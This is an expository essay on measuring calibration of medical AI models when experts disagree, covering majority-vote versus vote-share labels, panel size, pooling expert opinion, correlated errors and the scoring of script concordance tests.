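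Tao and colleagues' results for skin lesions are weaker evidence. The ISIC 2019 collection has no public record of individual dermatologists' readings, so they simulated nine readers for each image. Temperature scaling on majority labels left one network with an ECE of 18.7% against the simulated readings. But the simulated readers' error rate depends only on the lesion's diagnosis, so they are as likely to disagree about a textbook melanoma as about a borderline one. They match the consensus diagnosis 75% of the time on average, so any model that is nearly certain of its diagnoses will be overconfident by roughly 25 points or more, whatever the images look like.

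### Where the fault lies

These problems come from scoring against the majority vote, not from the formula for ECE. If one randomly chosen dermatologist, instead of a large panel, labels each of the 100 photographs described at the start, about 70 of the labels will be "malignant". The model that predicts 70% then has an ECE near zero, and the model that predicts 100% has an ECE of about 0.30.

The same holds for any model that correctly predicts the share of experts who favor each diagnosis. Across the cases where it gives its top diagnosis 70%, a randomly drawn expert will agree with that diagnosis 70% of the time on average. Such a model passes the calibration test when each case is labeled by one randomly drawn expert, but it fails under the same formula with majority labels because they merge the votes into one answer.

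Collecting more votes per case can make the problem worse. If only one person labels each image, the "majority label" is that person's opinion, so minority opinions appear in the labels as often as they do in the population. With more votes, the majority label more reliably reflects the most common opinion, and minority opinions appear less often. Tao and colleagues varied the number of votes per image in CIFAR-10H from 1 to 50. As the number rose, temperature scaling on majority labels left a larger error against sampled human labels.

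More flexible methods of recalibration don't help either. On ChaosNLI, the larger RoBERTa had an ECE of 11.36% on sampled labels after recalibration with a method that chooses a separate temperature for each case, and 11.55% with one that remixes the raw scores of all the answers. Both are worse than the 10.55% from ordinary temperature scaling. When Tao and colleagues fitted ordinary temperature scaling to the vote shares instead of the majority vote, the ECE was 3.22%.

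The title of Baan and colleagues' paper, *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, goes further than their evidence, which shows that calibration shouldn't be measured against the majority vote. They also object that ECE only checks averages over groups of cases, and using single expert labels doesn't fix this. If dermatologists split 90 to 10 on half of the lesions and 50 to 50 on the other half, a model that says 70% for all of them gets an ECE near zero. But calibration would have this weakness even if experts never disagreed. A model that gives every patient in a clinic a 20% chance of having a disease is calibrated if 20% of them have it.

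### Forecasting what a panel will decide

The majority label is most defensible when the vote itself is what one wants to predict. Suppose three dermatologists at a hospital vote on every suspicious lesion, and the majority decides whether to operate. If a model predicted with 98% confidence that the panel would vote "benign", the hospital might skip the meeting. The panel's decision is an observable event, like rain, so calibration has its ordinary meaning.

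The oracle scores badly because it reports the share of voters who chose the winning diagnosis, 70%, but is scored as if it had reported the probability that this diagnosis won. For anyone who has already seen the votes, that probability should be 100%.

The four researchers who devised the oracle argument later took a position close to this in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024). They say a model's probability can be read as its confidence that its answer is right or as the share of people who would give that answer. They consider both readings useful but doubt that one number can express both. A 50% chance that a lesion is malignant could mean that dermatologists are evenly divided about a sharp photograph, or that the model cannot make out a blurred one. The researchers would use the model's main probabilities for the spread of human opinion and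 estimate the risk of a mistake separately.

A forecast of the panel's decision has a cost, which is that the right number depends on the panel as well as the patient. If a share $q$ of experts would say "malignant" and the panel has an odd number $n$ of members who vote independently, the probability that "malignant" wins is

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

For a panel of three and $q = 0.7$, this is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The table gives the calibrated forecast for other panels.

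| Panel size | 55% of experts say malignant | 70% say malignant | 90% say malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 57% | 78% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 84% | 99% |
| 9 | 62% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 25 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For the lesions at the start of this section, the calibrated forecast is 78% if three dermatologists vote, 90% if nine do, and almost 100% if the panel is very large, even though the patients are the same. With a panel of one, the calibrated forecast is the expert distribution.

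Panel size therefore affects how good a model looks. If a model outputs 78% for all 100 lesions, its ECE will be about zero on a test set labelled by panels of three, 0.12 on one labelled by panels of nine, and 0.22 on one labelled by very large panels. Two studies could test the same model on the same patients and reach different conclusions about whether it is underconfident. The comparison of the two models at the start also depends on the large panel. With panels of three, the model that outputs 70% is off by 8 points and the one that outputs 100% is off by 22.

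A panel of four would tie on 26% of these lesions, so the forecast would also depend on how the hospital breaks ties. If the members discuss the case before they vote, or defer to the most senior one, their votes are not independent, and a panel of nine may behave more like a panel of three. A probability calibrated to a majority vote means little unless the developer states who votes, how many vote and under what rules. The model may need recalibrating if the hospital changes any of these.

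Tao and colleagues accept that some users will need calibration to majority labels, and suggest fitting the model to the spread of votes first, then rescaling it to the majority. They expect these two targets to conflict rarely in practice because the targets coincide when experts agree, but experts in dermatology often disagree.

### The majority as a stand-in for the truth

Most developers who use majority labels want to know whether the lesion is malignant, not how a panel would vote, and they assume the majority is usually right. There is a good argument for that assumption. If each dermatologist is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the 70% column of the table also gives the chance that the majority is right, which is 78% for a panel of three, 90% for a panel of nine, and approaches 100% as the panel grows. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use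 this result to argue against Baan and colleagues. Under these conditions, the vote share understates the probability that the majority diagnosis is correct, so a model that outputs 70% really is underconfident.

Wagner and Abend note that the result applies in some fields and not in others. It fails when experts make the same mistake for the same reason. If a benign lesion looks malignant to 70% of dermatologists, a panel of nine will get it wrong 90% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost always will. A larger panel is a more reliable measure of what most dermatologists think, but its majority is more likely to be correct only if most dermatologists are right about that kind of lesion.

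If the majority is sometimes wrong, measured calibration will be wrong too, and a larger test set won't help. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse this for yes-or-no diagnoses. Suppose a labeller says "malignant" for a share $a$ of benign lesions and a share $b$ of malignant ones, and these rates don't depend on the model's score. If a share $m$ of the lesions in some group is truly malignant, the share labelled malignant is

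$$a + (b - a)\,m.$$

The same formula works if the labeller is a panel that votes. Suppose the majority label is "malignant" for 10% of benign lesions and 80% of malignant ones, and the model is perfectly calibrated to the truth.

| Model's probability and true share malignant | Share with a malignant majority label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 73% |

The model looks 17 points overconfident on the lesions it rates most dangerous. Testing it on more patients would only measure this false gap more precisely. If the developer then recalibrates the model to the majority labels, its 90% predictions drop to 73%, and a model that was calibrated becomes miscalibrated. Hanada and Futami warn of this outcome and point out that a majority vote does not in general remove the bias. Their formula does not account for panels making more mistakes on borderline lesions than on obvious ones.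 They probably do, and if so, the distortion would be harder to predict.

### What happens to minority diagnoses

Majority labels distort scoring most for diagnoses that experts often suspect but rarely put first. Suppose that for each of another 100 photographs, 70% of dermatologists say "harmless mole" and 30% say "melanoma". With a large panel, melanoma never wins the vote, so it never appears in the answer key. To count as calibrated on every diagnosis, a model must give melanoma a 0% probability. A model that gives melanoma 30% is scored as overestimating it by 30 points.

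This can change a patient's care. At the 10% biopsy threshold from the earlier example, a doctor who took the expert distribution as the probability of melanoma would biopsy all 100 lesions, while one who used a model calibrated to very large panels would biopsy none.

With smaller panels, the biopsy decision depends on the number of voters. Melanoma wins the majority vote in 21.6% of panels of three and 9.9% of panels of nine. So a model calibrated to panels of three would recommend a biopsy for every patient, and one calibrated to panels of nine would narrowly recommend against it. Neither figure is necessarily the true chance of melanoma, which depends on how often the dissenting dermatologists are right. Nobody can determine that once a developer has discarded their votes.

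Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) found in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that real minority diagnoses can disappear in this way. Conformal prediction gives a doctor a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. The developer sets the probability that a diagnosis needs to enter the set so that the sets contain the correct answer for a chosen share of labelled cases. In this study, dermatologists labelled the cases by each ranking the plausible conditions, out of 419. Stutz and colleagues combined the rankings for each case into a weight for every condition. A first choice counted fully, a second choice half and a third choice a third, and the weights for each case added up to 1.

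They first followed the usual practice of treating the condition with the most weight as the only correct answer. They aimed for sets that would contain that answer 73% of the time, and they succeeded. But the sets covered only 62% of the experts' total weight on average. Some left out serious conditions that dermatologists had listed, including melanoma in one case.

Stutz and colleagues then replaced the single answer for each case with ten answers drawn at random according to the weights, so a condition with 30% of the weight was the correct answer about three times in ten. With the same model and nearly the same procedure, coverage of the experts' opinions rose to the intended 73%. Because conformal prediction does not use ECE, this is further evidence that merging the votes causes the problem.

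The improvement came with larger sets, which give a doctor more to rule out. The average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The larger sets also contained the top-weighted condition more often, so the gap between coverage of that condition and coverage of expert opinion as a whole stayed about the same. Drawing labels at random lowered the threshold for including a condition, so more of the less popular diagnoses were included even though the model was no better at recognizing them.

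## Is the share of experts who choose a diagnosis the probability that it is right?

A developer who keeps every vote avoids the distortions of the majority label, but a vote share only measures how many experts chose a diagnosis. People often confuse it with the experts' average credence, which is how likely they think the diagnosis is on average, or with the probability of disease given all the evidence, including how common the disease is in similar patients. In these three invented examples, each with a panel of ten dermatologists, melanoma and a harmless mole were equally likely at the start.

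| Panel | Vote share for melanoma | Average credence | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 votes to 0, each reader 60% sure, all with the same evidence | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 7 votes to 3, each reader right 80% of the time, independent errors | 70% | 62% | 99.6% |
| 7 votes to 3, each reader right 80% of the time, shared blind spots | 70% | 62% | about 75% |

### A unanimous panel that is only 60% sure

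In the first panel, every dermatologist thinks melanoma is a little more likely than not. If they have to name one diagnosis, they all name melanoma, and its vote share is 100%, because a vote doesn't record how confident the dermatologist is.

A dermatologist may vote for melanoma without thinking it likely. If she fears missing a cancer, she may write "melanoma" even when she thinks there is only a 30% chance of it. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, had six dermatologists diagnose 270 skin images and found that they leaned toward malignant diagnoses. The researchers consider this reasonable because missing a melanoma is so dangerous.

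Whether the average credence of 60% is the right probability depends on what each dermatologist knows. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, contrast two situations. If everyone has the same information and interprets it the same way, the group has no reason to be more or less sure than its members, so its credence should stay at 60%. If each person has different information, the group knows more than any one member. For example, if several climate experts each initially doubt that an event will happen, and private evidence raises each expert's credence to 90%, together they should be more than 90% sure.

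When the pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives the combined figure. It is easiest to write in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{combined odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_i \frac{\text{odds}_i}{\text{prior odds}}.$$

The prior odds are the odds before any expert looked at their own evidence, and $\text{odds}_i$ are expert $i$'s odds afterwards. Suppose ten dermatologists each run a different test on the same patient, and each ends up 60% sure of melanoma (odds of 1.5). If they started from even odds, each test slightly favoured melanoma, and the combined odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. But if they started at 80%, because the patient came from a clinic that mostly refers melanomas, each test was evidence against melanoma, and the ten together lower the probability to 0.02%.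 In both cases, the vote share for melanoma is 100% and the average credence is 60%.

Averaging also gives the wrong probability when one expert has evidence that another lacks. If one dermatologist's test raises her probability for a diagnosis from 50% to 90%, and her colleague's test is uninformative and leaves his at 50%, their average is 70%. But the probability is still 90%, because his test gave no reason to doubt hers. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that an average of different forecasts is underconfident. Dietrich and List conclude that averaging can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions but has no good justification as a way of finding the truth.

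### Seven votes to three

The second panel's figure of 99.6% depends on several assumptions. Each dermatologist says "melanoma" for 80% of melanomas and "mole" for 80% of moles. Their errors are independent, so one reader's mistake on a melanoma doesn't make another's more likely. A vote for melanoma is then four times as likely if the lesion is a melanoma as it would be otherwise. Each such vote multiplies the odds by 4 and each vote against divides them by 4, so starting from even odds, the result is

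$$\frac{4^7}{4^3} = 4^4 = 256 \text{ to } 1.$$

The dermatologists' average credence in melanoma is much lower, at 62%. A dermatologist who knows only her own reading should be 80% sure of it, so seven put the probability of melanoma at 80% and three put it at 20%.

This calculation depends only on the margin, which is four votes. A vote of 52 to 48 among 100 such readers would also give odds of 256 to 1, even though the vote share is barely above half. But readers who are each right 80% of the time should split about 80 to 20, so a vote that close would be good reason to doubt the assumptions. The lesion is probably harder than most, so the readers' usual accuracy would not apply to it. A 7 to 3 split is less suspicious, since about 20% of ten-reader panels would produce it.

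The other assumptions matter just as much. If only 1% of similar lesions are melanomas, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the same vote brings the probability to 72%, which is close to the 70% vote share only by coincidence. If the prior odds are even, but the dermatologists are cautious and say "melanoma" for 90% of melanomas and 40% of moles, a vote for melanoma multiplies the odds by 2.25, while a vote against divides them by 6. The 7 to 3 vote then gives a probability of 57%. Developers seldom know these error rates and have to estimate them.

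### Votes that share a blind spot

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, methods or working conditions. Dermatologists looking at the same photograph see the same glare and blur, and many learned from similar textbooks.

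For the third panel, the table uses a rough discount that counts the ten votes as two independent ones. This shrinks the margin of 4 votes to 0.8, so the odds are 4^0.8, or about 3 to 1, which gives the 75%. This is lower than the 80% that one reader's vote would justify, because a single vote has a margin of 1. The size of the discount is illustrative. A common formula for the effective number of $n$ equally correlated measurements is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. It gives two for a panel of ten if the correlation is 0.44, but it is designed for averages, not odds.

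Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, describe how such correlations could arise. In their model, jurors vote based on the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading. For example, if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, even an ideal juror would convict the wrong person. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence as an ideal juror would, but the chance of a correct verdict cannot exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In the published version of the paper (2004), they suggest that many expert panels work like this.

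Suppose that 10% of photographs are misleading in this sense, and each dermatologist agrees with an ideal reader 87.5% of the time. Each is then right 80% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125), as in the table. A vote of 7 to 3 makes it almost certain that an ideal reader would say "melanoma", so the probability of melanoma is 90%. It stays at 90% if the vote is 10 to 0 or 700 to 300. More readers of the same photograph can't raise it, though a biopsy could. So a 7 to 3 vote by readers who are right 80% of the time can imply a probability of 99.6%, 90% or 75%, depending on how their errors are related.

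Cino and colleagues provide evidence that dermatologists share blind spots. They trained five kinds of image network and found 823 images that all of them got wrong, when chance would have produced about three at most. They then showed 190 of these images, along with 80 that all the networks got right, to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience.

| | Images all networks got right | Images all networks got wrong |
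|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis correct | 49 of 74 (66%) | 45 of 152 (30%) |
| Kappa between majority diagnosis and correct label | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Kappa among the dermatologists | 0.456 | 0.275 |

The counts leave out images without a usable majority. If the dermatologists' errors were independent and scattered, their majority should match the correct label better than they match one another, as it did on the easier images. On the harder ones, they agreed with one another more than their majority agreed with the truth, which suggests they were making the same mistakes. Their majority missed all 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. Mislabelled images are an unlikely explanation, since biopsies had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels the researchers could trace. The two kinds of kappa are only roughly comparable, though. The researchers also chose the images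 for their difficulty, so the study can't show how common such shared mistakes are.

A panel of copies of one AI model is an extreme case. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small language model a set of medical exam questions, eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). If eight independent readers were each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, about one in 65,000 of their unanimous votes would be wrong.

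### Reading a vote share as a risk of disease

A model calibrated to vote shares estimates the probability that the next expert would choose a given diagnosis. If such a model gives 70% for melanoma, a doctor who reads that as the patient's risk of melanoma is misinterpreting it.

The vote share and the risk match only if the experts' false alarms and misses cancel out. Take a group of lesions to which the model gives the same probability, and suppose that a share $m$ of them is malignant. If the experts say "malignant" for a share $a$ of the benign lesions and a share $b$ of the malignant ones, the errors cancel only when

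$$a(1-m) = (1-b)m.$$

If experts detect 80% of malignant lesions and wrongly call 10% of benign lesions malignant, the average share of experts who diagnose malignancy equals the share of lesions that are malignant only if that share is one third.

The model's output is a disease risk only if this balance holds at every probability the model gives. It also has to hold among the patients of the clinic that uses the model, where melanoma may be less common than among the patients in the test. The diagnosis must also have a right answer, and there may not be one when experts disagree about where atypia ends and DCIS begins.

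The share of experts who choose a diagnosis would equal the probability that it is right if the experts never made mistakes, but then they would never disagree. The two could also be equal if the experts judged the probability correctly and the level of certainty they required varied evenly from 0% to 100%, but nothing in medical practice makes such an even spread likely. Suppose that every dermatologist correctly thinks a lesion has a 70% chance of being melanoma. With evenly spread thresholds, 70% of them have a threshold below 70% and write "melanoma", so the vote share equals the probability. If they all use a threshold of 50%, the vote share is 100%, although the probability is still 70%.

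Stutz and colleagues distinguish between experts' diagnoses and patients' true conditions in their work on sets of possible skin conditions. Their method guarantees that the sets will cover a chosen share of the diagnoses that experts would give. They consider this the best guarantee available, because nobody in their setting observes the true conditions. Whether the experts' diagnoses approximate those conditions well, they write, depends on the application. Where biopsies exist, a developer can compare the vote shares with the biopsy results.

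### Model confidence or human label variation?

Calibration is usually explained by saying that an event given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan and colleagues attribute some of the confusion in language research between a model's confidence and the variation in human answers to this explanation. The "event" could be the model's answer being correct, which we can check only over many cases, or a person choosing a particular label, which has its own frequency for each case.

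They prefer to use a model's main probabilities to represent variation in human judgments, partly because ordinary training teaches a model to predict labels and gives it no way to represent uncertainty about its own reliability. That uncertainty needs a separate tool, such as a second model that predicts the first one's errors, or an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreements show what they have not learned.

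The argument is less convincing for medicine. A model learns to predict whatever its training labels record. If the labels are dermatologists' votes, its probabilities will tend toward vote shares, but if they are biopsy results, its probabilities will tend toward the risk of disease. The meaning of the model's confidence also depends on how its answers are judged. Its confidence in melanoma is a disease probability when the answer is checked against a biopsy, but a forecast of the vote when it is checked against a panel's majority. Many language tasks have no equivalent of a biopsy, so for them the choice between model confidence and human variation may leave out nothing important.

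A single probability doesn't show how often experts disagree about a case. Suppose a model gives melanoma 50% for each of 100 lesions. Experts might be evenly split on every lesion, or they might all say "melanoma" for 50 lesions and "mole" for the other 50, with the model unable to distinguish the two groups. The model is calibrated to the votes in both scenarios, but two randomly chosen experts disagree half the time in the first and never in the second. Mimori and colleagues therefore train a model to predict how often experts will disagree about a case, as well as what they will say. It estimates a range of plausible vote shares for each case rather than one. On images from a study of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, this made the predicted rates of disagreement much better calibrated.

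### Is disagreement irreducible?

The debate overlaps with the standard distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, so more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself and remains however much training data is added. Baan and colleagues link model confidence to epistemic uncertainty and human variation to aleatoric uncertainty.

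Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* that experts' inconsistency "directly reflects the irreducible ambiguity in the labeling task". Their method estimates epistemic uncertainty as the variance between the predictions of models in an ensemble trained on hard labels. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty as the average of $p(1-p)$ across a second ensemble trained on soft labels from experts, where $p$ is each model's predicted probability of disease.

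If the soft labels are vote shares, this measure fails on the first two panels in the table at the start of this section. For the unanimous panel, a model that learned the vote share perfectly would have $p = 1$ and an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, although every dermatologist sees a 40% chance that the lesion is harmless. For the independent 7 to 3 panel, the measure is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25, although the votes together imply only a 0.4% chance of error, which would make $p(1-p)$ about 0.004.

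The evidence from physicians also suggests that some disagreement reflects missing information rather than irreducible uncertainty. In HealthBench, disagreement rose with missing information but not with genuine medical ambiguity. Using a separate set of tags, Borgohain and Mariathas similarly found that physicians split on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough. HealthBench is only indirect evidence about diagnosis, but a study by Cino and colleagues offers a more direct example. Dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because of poor quality, and such images were more common in the difficult group. Sharper photographs might remove that uncertainty.

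Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what information can be added. Stutz and colleagues describe much of the disagreement in dermatology as "irresolvable", meaning that more annotations would probably not reduce it, but a biopsy might still settle the diagnosis. Mimori and colleagues use "irreducible loss" for the penalty that remains when a model outputs the exact expert distribution. If experts split 70 to 30, that penalty is 0.21 on the yes-or-no Brier score. No model can do better at predicting a random expert's vote from the photograph alone, but a model might do better if it were also given which expert is voting and how cautious that expert usually is.

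Disagreement can still be a useful warning. Khalin and colleagues tested how well their method ranked cases by risk of error, so that a doctor could recheck the most doubtful ones. Compared with the next best method, it improved the results by 9% on a set of medical research questions and by 50% on an image classification task. A blurred photograph and a truly ambiguous lesion both deserve a second look, so the ranking can work without distinguishing them. But the doctor needs to distinguish them when deciding what to do next, because if the software labels a blurred photograph's uncertainty "irreducible", she has no reason to take another one.

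## Should a model be scored on matching the spread of expert opinion?

A model that predicts vote shares can be useful even though a vote share is not the patient's risk of disease. Suppose 55% of pathologists would diagnose a breast biopsy as DCIS and 45% as atypia. A surgeon who sees only "DCIS" doesn't know that a second pathologist would disagree almost half the time. If she sees the split, she can ask for another reading before she operates.

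Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), an article about labelling data for AI, that this kind of disagreement is information. It can come from the labeller, the case or the categories, and the pattern of votes helps show which. A pathologist who disagrees with everyone on every kind of slide is probably careless or badly trained. A slide that divides pathologists who otherwise agree is probably a hard one. If pathologists split between the same two diagnoses on slide after slide, the boundary between those diagnoses is probably vague.

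Barbara Plank made a similar case for language research in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She distinguishes mistakes from variation between plausible answers, and wants developers to keep that variation when they collect data, train models and evaluate them.

Predictions about expert opinion are easy to check, because a developer can show the same slide to another pathologist. For a slide on the border between atypia and DCIS, the spread of opinion may be the only thing a probability can match.

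### Mistakes in the spread

Matching the spread of expert opinion also means matching the experts' mistakes. Two of the three reference experts at first missed a tiny invasive cancer on one breast biopsy slide, so a model that matched all three first readings would give invasive cancer a probability of only 33%.

Experts may also disagree because of habit or outdated training. If a new guideline changes the definition of a disease and 30% of specialists keep using the old one, a model that matches the specialists will still assign a 30% probability to a diagnosis the guideline has ruled out. Similarly, a model calibrated to the doctors who split between OCD and schizophrenia would rate OCD as slightly more likely, against ICD-10's rules.

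Plank's distinction suggests removing the mistakes and keeping the rest, but the votes alone don't show which votes are mistakes. On the slide with the tiny cancer, the one expert who disagreed with the other two was right, so a developer who removed outlying votes as errors would have removed the correct diagnosis.

Whether to remove the mistakes depends on what the model is for. A hospital that wants to know how often its pathologists will disagree needs a forecast that includes their slips and habits, because the next pathologist will have them too. The objection is much stronger if a doctor uses the model's output to decide what to believe about the patient.

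### Whose opinions?

The spread of expert opinion also depends on who the experts are. If 80% of dermatologists and 40% of family doctors would call a certain mole melanoma, the share calling it melanoma is 60% in a pool with equal numbers of each and 76% in a pool with nine dermatologists for every family doctor. A model calibrated to the first pool would be 16 points too low for the second on this mole.

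The intended use often determines which pool of experts to choose, so the target need not be arbitrary. A family doctor deciding whether to refer a patient may want to know what the dermatologists at the local hospital would say, so those dermatologists are the pool. When no single group is the obvious choice, a developer can report the 80% and the 40% separately, because the blended 60% describes neither group and hides the difference between them.

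Deciding which experts to leave out is harder. Excluding experts because they often disagree with the majority is circular, since it creates the agreement that the developer then measures. Judging by Boberg and colleagues' study, years of experience aren't a reliable filter either, since the psychiatrists' agreement did not improve significantly with experience. Accuracy on cases with a biopsy result is a better test of an expert, but the more a developer relies on it, the more the target reflects biopsy results rather than what experts think.

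Language models can easily supply extra opinions, but they may understate how much experts disagree. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* compares 24 human experts with three language models on 180 questions about pathology. It counts ratings as agreeing when the middle half of them lie within one point of each other. By this rule, the experts agreed on 78% of the questions. When the researchers questioned GPT-4 repeatedly at its least random setting, its answers agreed on 99%. Even at more random settings, each of the three models agreed with itself more than the experts agreed with one another.

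### A test built on expert disagreement

Medical educators have scored people against the spread of expert opinion for more than two decades, using the script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues described in 2000. Each question briefly describes a patient, suggests a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a new finding. The examinee rates how the finding changes the case for that diagnosis or treatment, from −2 (much weaker) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much stronger). A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions, and its votes become the answer key.

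The "scripts" are the mental outlines of diseases that clinicians build with practice. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning* explains that the test is based on the assumption that as a person's scripts develop, their answers will agree more with those of experienced clinicians. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* says that partial credit for minority answers is meant to reflect the variety of real practice.

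An answer's credit is the number of panelists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Wan, Tor and Hudson give an example with a panel of ten in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*.

| Answer | Panelists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0/7 = 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0/7 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| +1 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| +2 | 7 | 7/7 = 1 |

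The key records the whole spread of expert answers, but the best strategy is to pick the most popular one. An examinee who thinks 70% of experts would say +2 should answer +2, and so should one who thinks they all would. Both get full credit, so the score doesn't reflect the difference between their estimates.

Letting examinees state probabilities wouldn't help if the credits stayed the same. Suppose an examinee could divide an answer among the five options and earn each option's credit in proportion. Stating the panel's exact split would earn 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.29 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.77, while putting 100% on +2 would earn 1. The credits reward exaggeration, so they are not a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, measured against the vote of a randomly chosen panelist, gives the exact split a lower expected penalty (0.46) than the exaggerated answer (0.60).

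The ten panelists who made the key would also earn an average credit of 0.77 for their own answers. An examinee who always chose the panel's most common answer would score higher than that average.

The rule also makes questions easier when experts disagree. If the ten panelists had split evenly, with two votes for each answer, any answer would earn full credit, even a blind guess. The rule doesn't reward an examinee for recognizing that the question is controversial.

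### Answering zero every time

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) showed in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* that this scoring can go badly wrong. They reanalysed the results of an earlier test and found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the examinees who used the scale as intended.

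The reason is that extreme answers earned less credit on average than answers near the middle. Lineberry and colleagues attribute this to a statistical artefact of the format, combined with the criteria for choosing questions. Five invented questions show how much the choice matters. One of two examinees always answers 0. The other always knows whether a finding counts for or against the diagnosis, but exaggerates by answering −2 or +2 whenever the finding is relevant.

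| Panel votes, from −2 to +2 | Credit for always answering 0 | Credit for right direction, exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0, 1, 8, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 3, 5, 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Average of these three** | **0.73** | **0.47** |
| 7, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 7 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| **Average of all five** | **0.50** | **0.68** |

The examinee who knows nothing scores much higher on the first three questions, but scores lower overall when two questions are added on which the panel favours an extreme answer. A test designer can therefore weaken the strategy by balancing the questions. However, a test of judgement under uncertainty needs findings that are open to interpretation, and panels probably choose ±2 less often for those.

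Lineberry and colleagues also argued that the scoring can make the key logically inconsistent. When a panel splits evenly between −1 and +1, for example, two contradictory answers earn full credit while the compromise between them earns nothing. They also found that studies of the test's reliability had mostly reported coefficient alpha, a measure based on how strongly the scores on different questions are related. Alpha doesn't show whether a different panel, or the same panel on another day, would produce the same key. They concluded that nobody should use this kind of scoring.

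Educators have kept using the test. The main evidence for it is that people with more clinical training score higher, which would be surprising if it measured only a habit of avoiding extremes. But senior clinicians resemble the panelists in training as well as in skill, so their higher scores could reflect either good reasoning or habits they share with the panel.

Defenders can also make a weaker claim for the test. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a 2026 study that used a scoring key from 13 geriatricians, describes its scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. That fairly describes what the key contains, but it leaves open whether agreeing with those 13 people makes someone better at treating pain.

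### Why the panelists differ

In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) retested ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had served on a panel nine months earlier. Each answered 15 cases again, gave reasons, and then saw the reasons of colleagues who had answered differently.

The experts were confident in their answers but often didn't repeat them. Agreement with their own earlier answers, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.33. The panel's overall split could still be stable. If every expert wavered between +1 and +2 on a case, a large panel might divide in the same proportions each time, though with different people on each side. A model could predict those proportions well, but the split wouldn't reflect two schools of thought.

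Much of the disagreement came from the questions. In 20% of the 150 responses, the experts said they wouldn't normally consider the proposed action, and in 36% they would have gathered more information first. Many also took into account what was feasible where they worked. An expert who can get an endoscopy the same afternoon may reasonably answer differently from one whose patients wait a month, and averaging their answers produces a recommendation that suits neither hospital.

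Even when groups of experts gave the same answer about the effect of a finding, they disagreed in 118 of 133 instances about how suitable the action had been beforehand. Two doctors might both answer +1 but treat the patient differently, because one moved from "bad idea" to "doubtful" and the other from "reasonable" to "clearly right".

After reading their colleagues' reasons, the experts changed their answers 20% of the time. Some of those changes probably corrected slips, and some may have been deference. The experts kept most of their answers, which supports the view that carelessness doesn't fully explain the spread. On average, they rated the opposing answers as "moderately compelling". Lineberry and colleagues found that the experts' thinking did not fit the usual interpretation of the scores, and suggested using such questions to help students learn instead.

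### Language models take the test

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues turned the script concordance test into a benchmark for AI. They gathered 750 questions from ten international collections, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared AI models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The early version of their paper, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested four models, and the 2025 version in *NEJM AI* tested ten.

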